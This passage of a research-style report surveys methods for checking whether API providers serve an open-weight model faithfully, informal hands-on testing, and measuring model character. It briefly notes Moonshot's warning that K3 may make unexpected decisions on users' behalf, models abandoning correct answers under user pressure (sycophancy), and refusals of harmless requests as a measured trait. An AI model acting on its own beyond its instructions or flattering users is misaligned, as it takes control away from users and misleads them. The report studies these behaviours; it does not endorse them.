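The contributor suspected the prompt template, so they built the prompts outside vLLM and sent them to the engine as finished text. Most of the failures disappeared. For security, vLLM had been dropping any template option that the template's code didn't explicitly declare, including the one that adds the marker opening the model's turn. Without that marker, K2 often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also turned empty messages into lists, and the template printed the list's code in the prompt. Finally, vLLM's parser expected labels such as "functions.search:2" and threw away calls that K2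 had labelled "search:2".

Moonshot corrected the template, and the contributor proposed changes to vLLM. With no change to the weights, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the report gives both 971 and 1,007), and F1 reached 0.84.

More than 300 calls still failed, some because K2 called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this with its Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the request. The API also relabels older tool calls before passing them to K2. The official baseline therefore comes from a service with safeguards that the released files don't contain. A provider that ran the weights perfectly could lose marks because it lacked an Enforcer, while adding one could raise the score of a provider running a compressed copy.

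That comparison is sensible for a customer who wants what Moonshot sells, but an evaluator describing the released model needs a baseline made from the weights, like the one the Endpoint Accuracy Index uses.

Known-answer tests also miss most mild compression, whatever the baseline. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, the copy scored higher, with 33.2% against 29.6%. A dishonest provider can also recognise published questions and send only those to the genuine model.

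### Comparing samples of text

A tester can check whether answers from the endpoint and answers from the reference appear to come from the same source, without marking them right or wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this approach for language-model APIs. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the endpoint. The hypothesis to test is that $P = Q$ for all the chosen prompts.

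The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and compares them in pairs. The similarity $k$ of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers match at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 11. The result is $12 + 14 - 2 \times 11 = 4$. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal, so the result would be close to zero. To decide whether 4 is too large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time. The endpoint fails if the real result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

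Gao and colleagues tried this on five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, asking for 50-token continuations of 25 fragments from Wikipedia. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions. They also tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded that company.

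A failed test doesn't mean the answers are worse. On a programming benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the test statistic and the difference in accuracy. Even a trivial difference in output can cause a failure. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that one endpoint failed every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the failure rate to 21%.

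Their own test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, so the requests can look like ordinary traffic. For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 reference answers with the official weights. The tester scores every answer, including the endpoint's, by how far down the official model's list of likely next tokens its words fall. The endpoint's rank $r$, between 0 and 1, is the share of reference answers with lower scores, with ties broken at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten ranks should be above 0.9. If 25 are, the endpoint is producing unlikely words too often.

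The test measures the departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_j - \frac{j - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the ranks for the $n$ prompts, sorted from smallest to largest. Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on endpoints that sent some share of requests to a compressed copy. The table gives each test's power averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%, using 100 requests per audit. Flagging endpoints at random 5% of the time would give a power of 5%.

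| Substitute | Rank test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Both tests are reasonably good at detecting 4-bit copies of 16-bit models but nearly useless for detecting 8-bit copies. An endpoint that passes may therefore still be serving a mildly compressed model, which matters if the evaluation depends on borderline answers.

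### When only some requests go to a substitute

A provider can save money by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Outright substitution happens among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), cited by Zhang, Zhang and Qin in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), reports that about 45.8% of these resellers' endpoints failed an identity check and that one sold as GPT-5 resembled the far smaller GLM-4-9B. Established hosts have more to lose, so the problem is probably much rarer among them.

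Cai and colleagues tested whether text-only checks can catch a provider that tries to avoid detection, and found a way around each one. Classifiers trained to distinguish compressed models' text from the originals' were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name revealed its family but not its size or precision, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model, the equality test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that served only the original model. A provider could also watch for repeated prompts or known benchmark questions and answer those with the original model.

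Legitimate differences between providers make mixtures even harder to detect. Providers choose their own default temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, and a fair test shouldn't fail them for it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of the equality and rank tests so that a range of such configurations would pass. With those thresholds and 200 requests, neither test detected a mixture in which 10% of answers came from another model.

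Their own method relies on the fact that a changed setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute produces a few very strange ones. The tester runs each returned answer through the official weights and calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ measures how surprising the token at position $t$ is to the model, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the average and variance of the surprise that the model's own choices would produce there. The software finds the temperature at which the $z$ values for the whole batch balance around zero, which absorbs most differences in settings. It then counts the answers that still have $z$ above 3. An endpoint fails if the count exceeds a threshold of between 5 and 8 in 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

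Mei and colleagues tested this method on 26 honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and none failed more than 6.9% of simulated audits. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting, the method detected a 10% mixture at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The method is much better at detecting a different model than a compressed one. Endpoints that served 4-bit weights almost always passed the check when answers were short. In one setting, the previous Qwen release also went almost undetected, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. But the method works on ordinary prompts with one answer each, so an evaluator could apply it to the evaluation's own transcripts. This largely avoids the problem of providers treating audits differently, because the audited answers are the ones the evaluator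 will report.

### How many requests a check needs

Before the audit begins, Zhang and colleagues calculate how many requests to send. In their method, IRIS, the tester prompts an endpoint for short random strings, such as digits or coin tosses. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and their biases differ, so some strings are much more typical of one model than another. The tester collects strings from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then defines a "tell", a response that the trusted model would almost never produce.

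Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and $q$ the share of the substitute's responses that contain a tell. Each request then has a chance of $\varepsilon q$ of exposing the substitute. The chance that $m$ requests all fail to do so is $(1 - \varepsilon q)^m$, which is at most $\exp(-\varepsilon q m)$. To keep this below $d$, the tester needs

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/d)}{\varepsilon \times q}$$

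Suppose a provider sends 10% of its traffic to a substitute model, 20% of the substitute's responses contain a sign that identifies it, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of missing the substitution. The tester then needs $m = \ln(20)/(0.1 \times 0.2) \approx 150$ requests. If the provider sends only 1% of its traffic to the substitute, the tester needs about 1,500.

This calculation assumes that a single tell is enough to show a mismatch, which is safe only if matching endpoints almost never produce one. If 1% of responses from a matching endpoint contain a tell, 150 requests will produce at least one 78% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, that rate has to be no more than $0.05/150$, or one in 3,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 9,000 reference responses with no tells.

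The alternative is to require several tells. If an honest endpoint produces tells in 1% of responses, the example mixture would produce them in 2.9%. Distinguishing these rates with a 5% risk of either mistake takes roughly 600 requests, four times the original number. If the two models are so similar that no response clearly separates them, the number of requests needed grows with the square of $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the substituted share quadruples it.

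Zhang and colleagues built mixtures from the real responses of 17 commercial and open models. With 80 requests, IRIS caught 85% of the mixtures in which 30% of the traffic was substituted, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest endpoints. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models because they were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were close relatives, which a provider would choose as substitutes if it wanted to avoid complaints.

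### Token probabilities and verifiable inference

Some providers return token probabilities, which a tester can compare with those computed from the official weights. Running the provider's finished answer through the official model in one pass gives the probabilities at every position, often three to five times faster than generating the answer. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, although differences in inference engines and hardware still change the probabilities slightly. In their March 2025 survey, DeepSeek returned the top 20 probabilities at each position and Google's Vertex AI the top five, while Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none.

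If the provider returns only text, the tester can still calculate the probability that the official weights assign to each token. But the average of these probabilities alone is easy to fake. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could serve a 4-bit model and adjust the temperature until the average looked right.

A stricter proposed check uses the sampling seed, the number that starts an engine's random-number generator. With the same seed and sampling code, the tester can predict which token the engine should draw at each step. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match, and a mismatch usually involves a near tie between candidate tokens. In tests on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, the check identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Compressing only the engine's stored intermediate results to 8 bits was harder to detect, typically taking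 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

To check outputs sampled above temperature 0, a tester needs the provider to accept a seed with each request and disclose how it samples. No seed is necessary at temperature 0, so a tester with the weights can run spot checks today without the provider's permission. These would find an honest mistake, such as a wrong template. But a dishonest provider could pass these checks by using the genuine model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for everything else.

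Even this method depends on a judgement about which differences are acceptable. When running the same Qwen3-30B-A3B weights, Hugging Face's library differed from vLLM by about as much as the 8-bit compression did. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main baseline for that model. Another tester could reasonably include it, since people do run models that way, but would then fail to detect more cases of compression.

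A provider could also send a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. The provider has to modify its inference engine to produce the fingerprint. The fingerprint also shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run it through the official one to get the fingerprint, although that would use up most of the savings.

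Cryptography offers the strongest guarantee in principle. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider proves that it did a calculation correctly, and the customer can check the proof without repeating the calculation. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to produce a proof for each pass through the model. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days, so this method won't be practical for trillion-parameter models soon.

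Trusted hardware is much closer to practical use. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed statement of which software and weights are inside. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Their experiment doesn't show the slowdown for a model spread over eight or sixteen GPUs.

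Customers can rely on these statements only if the provider offers them, somebody publishes the values that a correct installation should produce, and the customers trust the hardware manufacturer. Even then, the statement would show that the provider loaded the right files and software, but a bad template in that software could still spoil the answers. As recently as October 2026, Mei and colleagues designed their test for APIs that return only text.

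### Checking without a reference deployment

Most of these methods need a running copy of the official weights. Tests such as API-TAIL need the copy for only a few minutes, but the model still has to fit in memory.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's API as the reference instead. It takes token probabilities from DeepSeek's own service for 12 short prompts, sends each prompt to other providers 50 times, and compares the frequency of each answer with those probabilities. A score near zero means the frequencies match. DeepSeek's service scored −0.0007 against its own probabilities. All six outside providers failed, with scores from 0.12 for DeepInfra to 0.57 for Aliyun.

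A mismatch could mean that a provider changed the weights, the precision or a setting, or that DeepSeek's own service differs from the released files. The test can't distinguish between these causes, so it doesn't show that all six were serving the wrong model. A difference in DeepSeek's service deserves serious attention as an explanation when every outside provider's results differ from the developer's. Wu and colleagues also found little relationship between these scores and accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

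A tester using this approach should first measure how much the reference varies. *KBF* (2026), another audit based on the official API, counts an endpoint as the same if it differs from the reference no more than the reference differs from itself. Comparing providers only with one another is less informative. Zhang and colleagues did this for one open-weight model and could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers, so they had no majority to treat as correct.

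It would help a lot if someone with a suitable server ran the official weights once in a documented configuration and published the outputs as a reference for others. Gao and colleagues have already released a million answers from five models, including compressed versions. The published tool-call set works the same way, except that its answers come from Moonshot's API.

| Check | What the tester compares with | Could published outputs replace a local copy? |
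|---|---|---|
| Tool-call F1 | One official response per conversation | Yes |
| Equality test | Several reference answers per prompt | Yes |
| Short-answer frequencies | Token probabilities for 12 prompts | Yes |
| Random strings (IRIS) | Many strings from the reference and likely substitutes | Yes |
| Rank test | 100 reference answers per prompt, plus a score for the new answer | No, because the weights must score the new answer |
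| API-TAIL | The weights' probabilities for each new answer | No, for the same reason |
| Shared seed | The weights' predicted token at each step | No, for the same reason |

The equality test uses 25 prompts with ten answers of 50 tokens each, or 12,500 tokens in total. A tester could collect the same number from an endpoint for a few cents and run the comparison on a laptop. The short-answer test would be just as easy, and probabilities from the official weights would remove the doubt about DeepSeek's service.

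The weakness of published references is that providers can read the prompts too. Whoever runs the reference could release new prompts for each round of audits, but a provider could still learn to recognise their style. The outputs also need a record of the exact template and engine that produced them. For example, if someone had published reference answers from Kimi K2 on vLLM before the template was repaired, other testers would have been comparing endpoints against a broken setup. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, sampling settings, tokenizer, request format and even the client's region the same when comparing endpoints, and the same list would work for published references.

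## Testing a model by hand

After finding a trustworthy endpoint, most people learn what the model is like to use by giving it their own prompts and reading the answers. Many users call this vibe-testing.

Testers often use prompts from their own work. Bochinski (2026), in *The Kimi K3 Moment*, ran Kimi K3 alongside Claude on ordinary coding jobs and couldn't tell them apart in quality or token use. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, found K3 usable in an existing set-up but preferred Claude Opus for difficult coding decisions. Both could be right, since they gave the models different work.

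Other testers compare models' answers to the same prompt. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, recommends treating this as a job interview. In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, he asks four models for a paragraph about someone who is holding their newborn and has 47 words left to speak in their life. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the words. GPT-5 counted them correctly but tended towards complex metaphors. Kimi K2 Thinking, the only open-weight model of the four, wrote some interesting phrases, but its story didn't quite make sense.

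A few people test every new release with the same prompt. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, describes 21 months of asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. K3 used 13,241 reasoning tokens and 3,417 answer tokens on its drawing, which cost 25 cents. For about a year, better models tended to draw better pelicans, but that correlation has mostly disappeared. For example, GLM-5.2 now draws a better pelican than Claude Fable 5, although Willison doesn't consider it to be in Fable's class. Willison tells readers not to compare models this way, but still finds the prompt useful for estimating cost and for comparing releases within one family.

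The slowest method is to keep using a model for weeks. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Thane Ruthenis, who at first found the summaries from Deep Research, an AI research tool, dense with information and enjoyable to read. After longer use, Ruthenis decided that most of them were "just AI slop underneath".

### How common this is

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Habba et al., 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly all had a technical background, and 92% used AI every day. 82% said they had tested a model in this informal way. That figure probably overstates how common this is among ordinary users, since people who test models for fun are more likely to answer a survey about it.

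When asked how they do it, 73% said they try tasks from their own work and 65% compare models' answers. About 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handles them, and 39% rerun the same prompt to check for consistency. Only 18% have a "golden prompt" that they always use, as Willison does.

Correctness was still the most common criterion, cited by 92% of respondents, compared with 59% for clarity, 41% for fit with their own way of working and 33% for tone. "Vibe" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since these people are largely checking whether the answer is right.

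Of the respondents who answered the question, 86% (apparently 38 of 44) had also come across a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. Even so, respondents' impressions tended to match published results. Asked to rate how closely they match on a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6, and fewer than a quarter chose a number below the midpoint.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons: 20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads, and ten blog posts and news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one actual prompt or task, and give an opinion in words. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests, then checked them by hand. The collection shows what testers vary, but not how common any habit is, because the researchers selected the 40 for variety.

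### Personal prompts and personal judgement

Itzhak and colleagues use the survey and the collection to define vibe-testing as a practice in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. They list seven features of the question, such as how difficult it is, how much it leaves unsaid and how strict its format is. They also list eleven features of the judgement, including correctness, clarity, mental effort for the reader, reliability, and whether the model resists what the user wants.

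A user's profile has two parts, $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$. The input part turns a general task into the prompt that this user would write. The output part gives each quality $d$ a weight $w_d$ from 1 to 5. Let $j_d$ be 1 if answer A is better on that quality, −1 if answer B is better and 0 for a tie. In simplified form, the user's verdict is then

$$V = \sum_d w_d \, j_d$$

and A wins if $V$ is positive. One of the paper's profiles, a student new to Python, gives clarity a weight of 5, human-likeness 5 and workflow fit 2. An advanced developer gives them 3, 1 and 5. Suppose answer A is clearer and sounds more human, answer B fits better into the user's work, and they tie on everything else. The student's total is $5 + 5 - 2 = 8$, so A wins. The developer's is $3 + 1 - 5 = -1$, so B wins, although both users read the same two answers and agreed about every quality.

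### When a personal prompt changes the winner

To see whether personal prompts matter in practice, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 problems from each of two programming benchmarks and had GPT-5.1 rewrite them for four invented users. One original problem is a single-sentence request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in one bit. The rewrite for one of the users, a student, adds requests for an explanation before each block of code, a recap, and some small experiments to try. As a control, the researchers also made rewrites that changed the wording but added nothing about the user.

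Up to three AI models then judged pairs of answers from each user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won automatically. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on MBPP+, one of the benchmarks.

| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
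| Neutral rewrite | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |

In the comparisons judged for the beginner, GPT-5.1 won only 3% on the original prompts. There were almost no ties, so gpt-oss-20b won about 97%. GPT-5.1 won 77% with personalised prompts but only 6% with neutrally rewritten ones, so new wording alone doesn't explain the increase to 77%.

The difference comes mainly from the models' default styles. GPT-5.1 tends to go straight to a short solution, while gpt-oss-20b writes like a tutor, which a judge acting on a beginner's behalf prefers. GPT-5.1 also gives explanations when prompted for them. Differences in ability mattered little on the original prompts, since both models solved about 94% of the problems.

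The winner didn't change for everyone. The researcher still preferred gpt-oss-20b, and the advanced developer still preferred GPT-5.1, though by a smaller margin. The results changed much less in a comparison of two Qwen models. Even rewrites that added only one to three words, such as "simple", raised GPT-5.1's share for the beginner from 3% to 16%.

The size of the effect depends on the prompt writer and the judges. In another run, Qwen3-32B wrote the personalised prompts and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge. GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose only to 40%, so it still lost. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the change of judges is responsible. But their other results imply that the two remaining judges had given GPT-5.1 at least 65% on the first set of rewrites, so the prompts probably mattered too.

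There is also little human evidence for the reversal. Six graduate students judged a small sample of the answers. On original prompts, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the AI judges 89%. On personalised prompts, they agreed with each other 40% of the time and with the AI judges 50%, but the sample included just eight comparisons of this kind, and the paper calls the result inconclusive. The students found the long answers tiring and sometimes skimmed them. They also had to judge on behalf of an imaginary user, whereas someone testing a model by hand knows what they want.

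Every task was a programming question with a single reply, and each model answered each prompt once. The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a benchmark's plain wording can favour one model's default style. The experiment didn't include the long conversations in which people form many of their opinions.

### What hands-on testing can catch

Some behaviors appear only when a model works for a long time on a loosely specified job. Moonshot AI warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into a small problem or an unclear request, and advises users to set firm limits in the system prompt. None of the benchmarks in Moonshot's launch announcement for K3 measures this tendency directly, but a developer who leaves K3 working on a real project for an afternoon may well see it.

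A person can also follow up on an odd answer. In April, Willison (2026) had GLM-5.1 draw a pelican. The drawing was excellent, but the model then added an animation that moved the bird out of position. When Willison pointed out the problem, GLM-5.1 found the conflict in the code and fixed it. A benchmark that allowed only one attempt would have recorded the failure but not the recovery, which matters at least as much to someone who plans to work with the model.

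Mollick argues in One Useful Thing that good benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, leaving few ways to measure writing, empathy or business advice. He asked several models, ten times each, to rate a business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10. Each model's scores were fairly consistent, but scores differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. Mollick would have given it 2 at most. A difference of three or four points matters a lot to someone who wants business advice, and no science benchmark would reveal it.

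Developers also can't easily train a model for a personal prompt that only one person uses, though they can more easily do so for a famous one. Willison doubts that companies train on the pelican prompt, because the drawings would be better if they did, but he thinks Google may have trained Gemini on animals riding vehicles in general. Even an obscure prompt becomes easier to train for once the tester sends it to the developer's own service.

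### How impressions go wrong

A few answers are weak evidence. Suppose two equally good models each produce a good drawing half the time. If a tester asks each once, there is a 50% chance that one drawing will be good and the other bad, which would make one model look better than the other. Repeating the prompt ten times, as Mollick does, makes this error less likely. Most people in the survey by Itzhak and colleagues don't usually repeat a prompt, and half of them make up their tests as they go.

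Expectations can also influence the verdict. 爱范儿's *连夜实测Kimi K3，建议改名Kable* (2026), a review from a Chinese technology outlet, praises a public vote in which users compare two anonymous models, because hiding the names reduces the brand's influence. In their own overnight test, though, the reviewers knew they were using K3. Testers don't always find what they expect. Bochinski expected an open model to be sloppier than Claude but concluded that it wasn't.

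Another reason to be cautious about other people's impressions of a model is that a reader can't easily tell a paid opinion from a sincere one, especially if the post gives no prompts or answers to check. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) mentions an alleged scandal on X over paid influencers and K3.1 Pro.

Without a record, a tester may never discover why an impression was wrong. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* describes its writer's casual games against OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high, in which both models seemed to play terribly. The writer then recorded one game against each of the major models of the time. This time o3 was one of only two models to complete a game without inventing moves or positions, and o4-mini played the best chess of all for 15 moves before it lost track. The writer, who had to rely on memory for the wording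 of the earlier prompt, now suspects that the casual games went badly because it asked for "blindfolded" chess.

Ruthenis's objection is harder to answer. In the passage that Willison quotes, he argues that a developer can make a model seem cleverer by giving it a better personality, and guesses that this explains most of the affection for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-20b shows how strongly presentation can affect a verdict when both answers are correct. Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because a pleasant manner affects every answer.

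A model's manner is relevant when describing its character, but it is a mistake to treat that manner as evidence of ability. Testers can reduce the risk of this mistake by recording separately whether an answer was right and whether they liked it. Using tasks from their own work also helps, because they know enough to spot a confident error. Time helps too, as it did for Ruthenis, but early reviewers have little of it. Bochinski published two days after K3's launch, and 爱范儿 published the morning after.

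The complaints about small samples and missing records apply to careless testing more than to the method, since anyone can save transcripts and repeat prompts. A comment on the chess post advises deciding what counts as a pass before prompting the model, and narrowing the task until the answer is clearly true or false. That works for chess moves but less well for tact or warmth, where testers need other tools, such as questionnaires, behavioural tests and votes between anonymous answers. Mollick thinks informal impressions are enough for one person choosing a model for daily use, but not for an organisation whose model will advise hundreds of employees.

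### Judging the service instead of the model

A tester may form an opinion of an open-weight model by using a hosted service, then apply that opinion to the weights. On 18 July, Bochinski described K3 as "a download away", but the weights were not out yet. Bochinski had therefore used a hosted service and could not have compared it with the weights.

Chat apps can add abilities that the weights don't have. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus is a hosted version of an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, according to a Qwen researcher quoted by Willison. The hosted version accepts 1 million tokens, while the model natively supports 256,000. It can also search the web and run code, so good answers about this week's news probably come from the search tool.

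A service may also add instructions that the user never sees. When Willison sent K3 the pelican prompt, the service counted 95 input tokens, although OpenAI's tokenizer counts 10 for the same sentence. The service counted 86 for the word "hi". Willison suspects a hidden system prompt of about 85 tokens, which K3 refused to reveal. Some of those tokens may be ordinary template markers. But if they include instructions about tone, anyone who tests K3 through that service is judging Moonshot's instructions along with its model.

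Default settings can be just as misleading. In July, Willison tried DeepSeek V4 Flash through OpenRouter at its default reasoning effort and got a pelican hovering over a bicycle in pieces. At high effort, the model drew a much better one. He had only one drawing from each level, so luck may have played a part, but anyone who stopped after the first would have thought poorly of the model. K3 had the opposite problem because it offered only maximum effort at launch. Users who found it thorough but slow and expensive in July were partly describing that setting. By October, Willison could run it at low, medium and maximum effort.

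How a tester switches between models can spoil the comparison. Moonshot AI says that K3's output may become highly unstable if the user switches to it mid-session from another model. Switching mid-session is an easy way to compare models in a coding tool that offers several, and a user who did so would probably blame K3 for the instability.

The table lists some common impressions that may come from the service. Franzen reports that Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro at two speeds, that the faster one costs twice as much for new input and output, and that Moonshot claims both are equally intelligent.

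| Impression | Possible cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is slow | A busy provider or a cheaper speed tier | Try the faster tier or another provider |
| It is careless | Low reasoning effort by default | Repeat the prompt at high effort |
| It knows recent news | A web search tool | Ask again through an API with no tools |
| Its tone never changes | A hidden system prompt | Send "hi" and look at the input token count |
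| It became erratic during a session | A switch from another model, or lost reasoning | Start a new session in the developer's own tool |

Someone who has only a chat app can't do most of these checks. They can still note the app, the date and the mode they selected, and describe their findings as applying to "Kimi K3 in the Kimi app". It is also useful to record which compressed copy of a model was tested. In August, Willison tried two of Unsloth's copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, of 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB, on a DGX Spark and reported which copy produced each drawing. A reader who gets a better or worse pelican drawing from the full model can then start by checking whether compression explains the difference.

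## Measuring a model's character

Users may describe a model as warm, cautious or quick to flatter. Such a tendency is part of the model's character only if it persists when the tester rewords the prompt, starts a new session, or switches to another endpoint that runs the released weights correctly. If it disappears after the switch, it probably came from the original service.

A rating of a single reply, such as its warmth on a scale from 1 to 10, mixes several influences:

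$$\text{rating} = m + p + s + e + \text{chance}$$

A model's score on a character test reflects the model's own tendency, the prompt, anything earlier in the session, and the endpoint. If one model scores 8 for friendliness through its developer's app and another scores 5 through a plain API, a hidden instruction in the app to be friendly could account for the whole difference. Testers can average out the effects of the prompt and the session by using many prompts and fresh sessions, but the endpoint affects every reply until they try another one.

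The formula is a simplification, because a stable tendency can depend on the situation. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures how often models abandon an answer under pressure from the user. When the user stated a contrary opinion, a Claude Haiku model abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When the user only expressed doubt, it abandoned wrong answers 17.5 points more often than right ones. "Sycophantic" is too crude a description of this model, but "gives in to stated opinions" could still describe its character if the pattern recurs.

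An accuracy benchmark can't measure a model's character, because it reduces each answer to right or wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one admits that it doesn't know and the other invents a source. They get the same score, but most people would trust them very differently. Right answers can also differ in length, tone, and how much they lecture the reader.

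### Personality questionnaires

The oldest approach is to ask the model about itself. The tester presents statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", asks the model to rate its agreement, and averages the ratings for each trait. Most studies use the Big Five human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ratings predict behaviour in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave questionnaires to 12 models, ten of them open-weight, and then set tasks adapted from psychology. For example, a card game measured risk-taking, and moral dilemmas tested whether a model changed its answer to match a user's. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with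 the 50% expected by chance.

These results might mean only that human traits are the wrong ones to measure in a language model. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), using 300 new questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. AI judges rated all the replies on the same traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

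The people and the AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, so they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings (the correlation squared). Noisy ratings can't explain the low correlation, since they were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

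Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but models that called themselves wordy didn't reliably write more words.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, got better results by asking about a specific task, for example whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this card game. They tested each of 11 models under about 54 combinations of settings. The first two columns of figures show how closely a model's stated attitudes or intentions matched its behaviour as the settings varied. The last column shows how well behaviour in one kind of session matched behaviour in the other.

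| Behaviour | Match in the same conversation | Match in separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Models' stated intentions about sycophancy predicted their behaviour only while those statements were still in the conversation, apparently because being asked about their intentions influenced what they did next. Implicit bias hardly changed between sessions, but the models that expressed the strongest intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. When intentions and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, showed a clear positive match between the two overall.

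The last column is the best place to start when describing a model's character. By that measure, implicit bias persisted across sessions but sycophancy didn't, at least in these tasks. A tester can check whether a trait persists without asking the model about itself.

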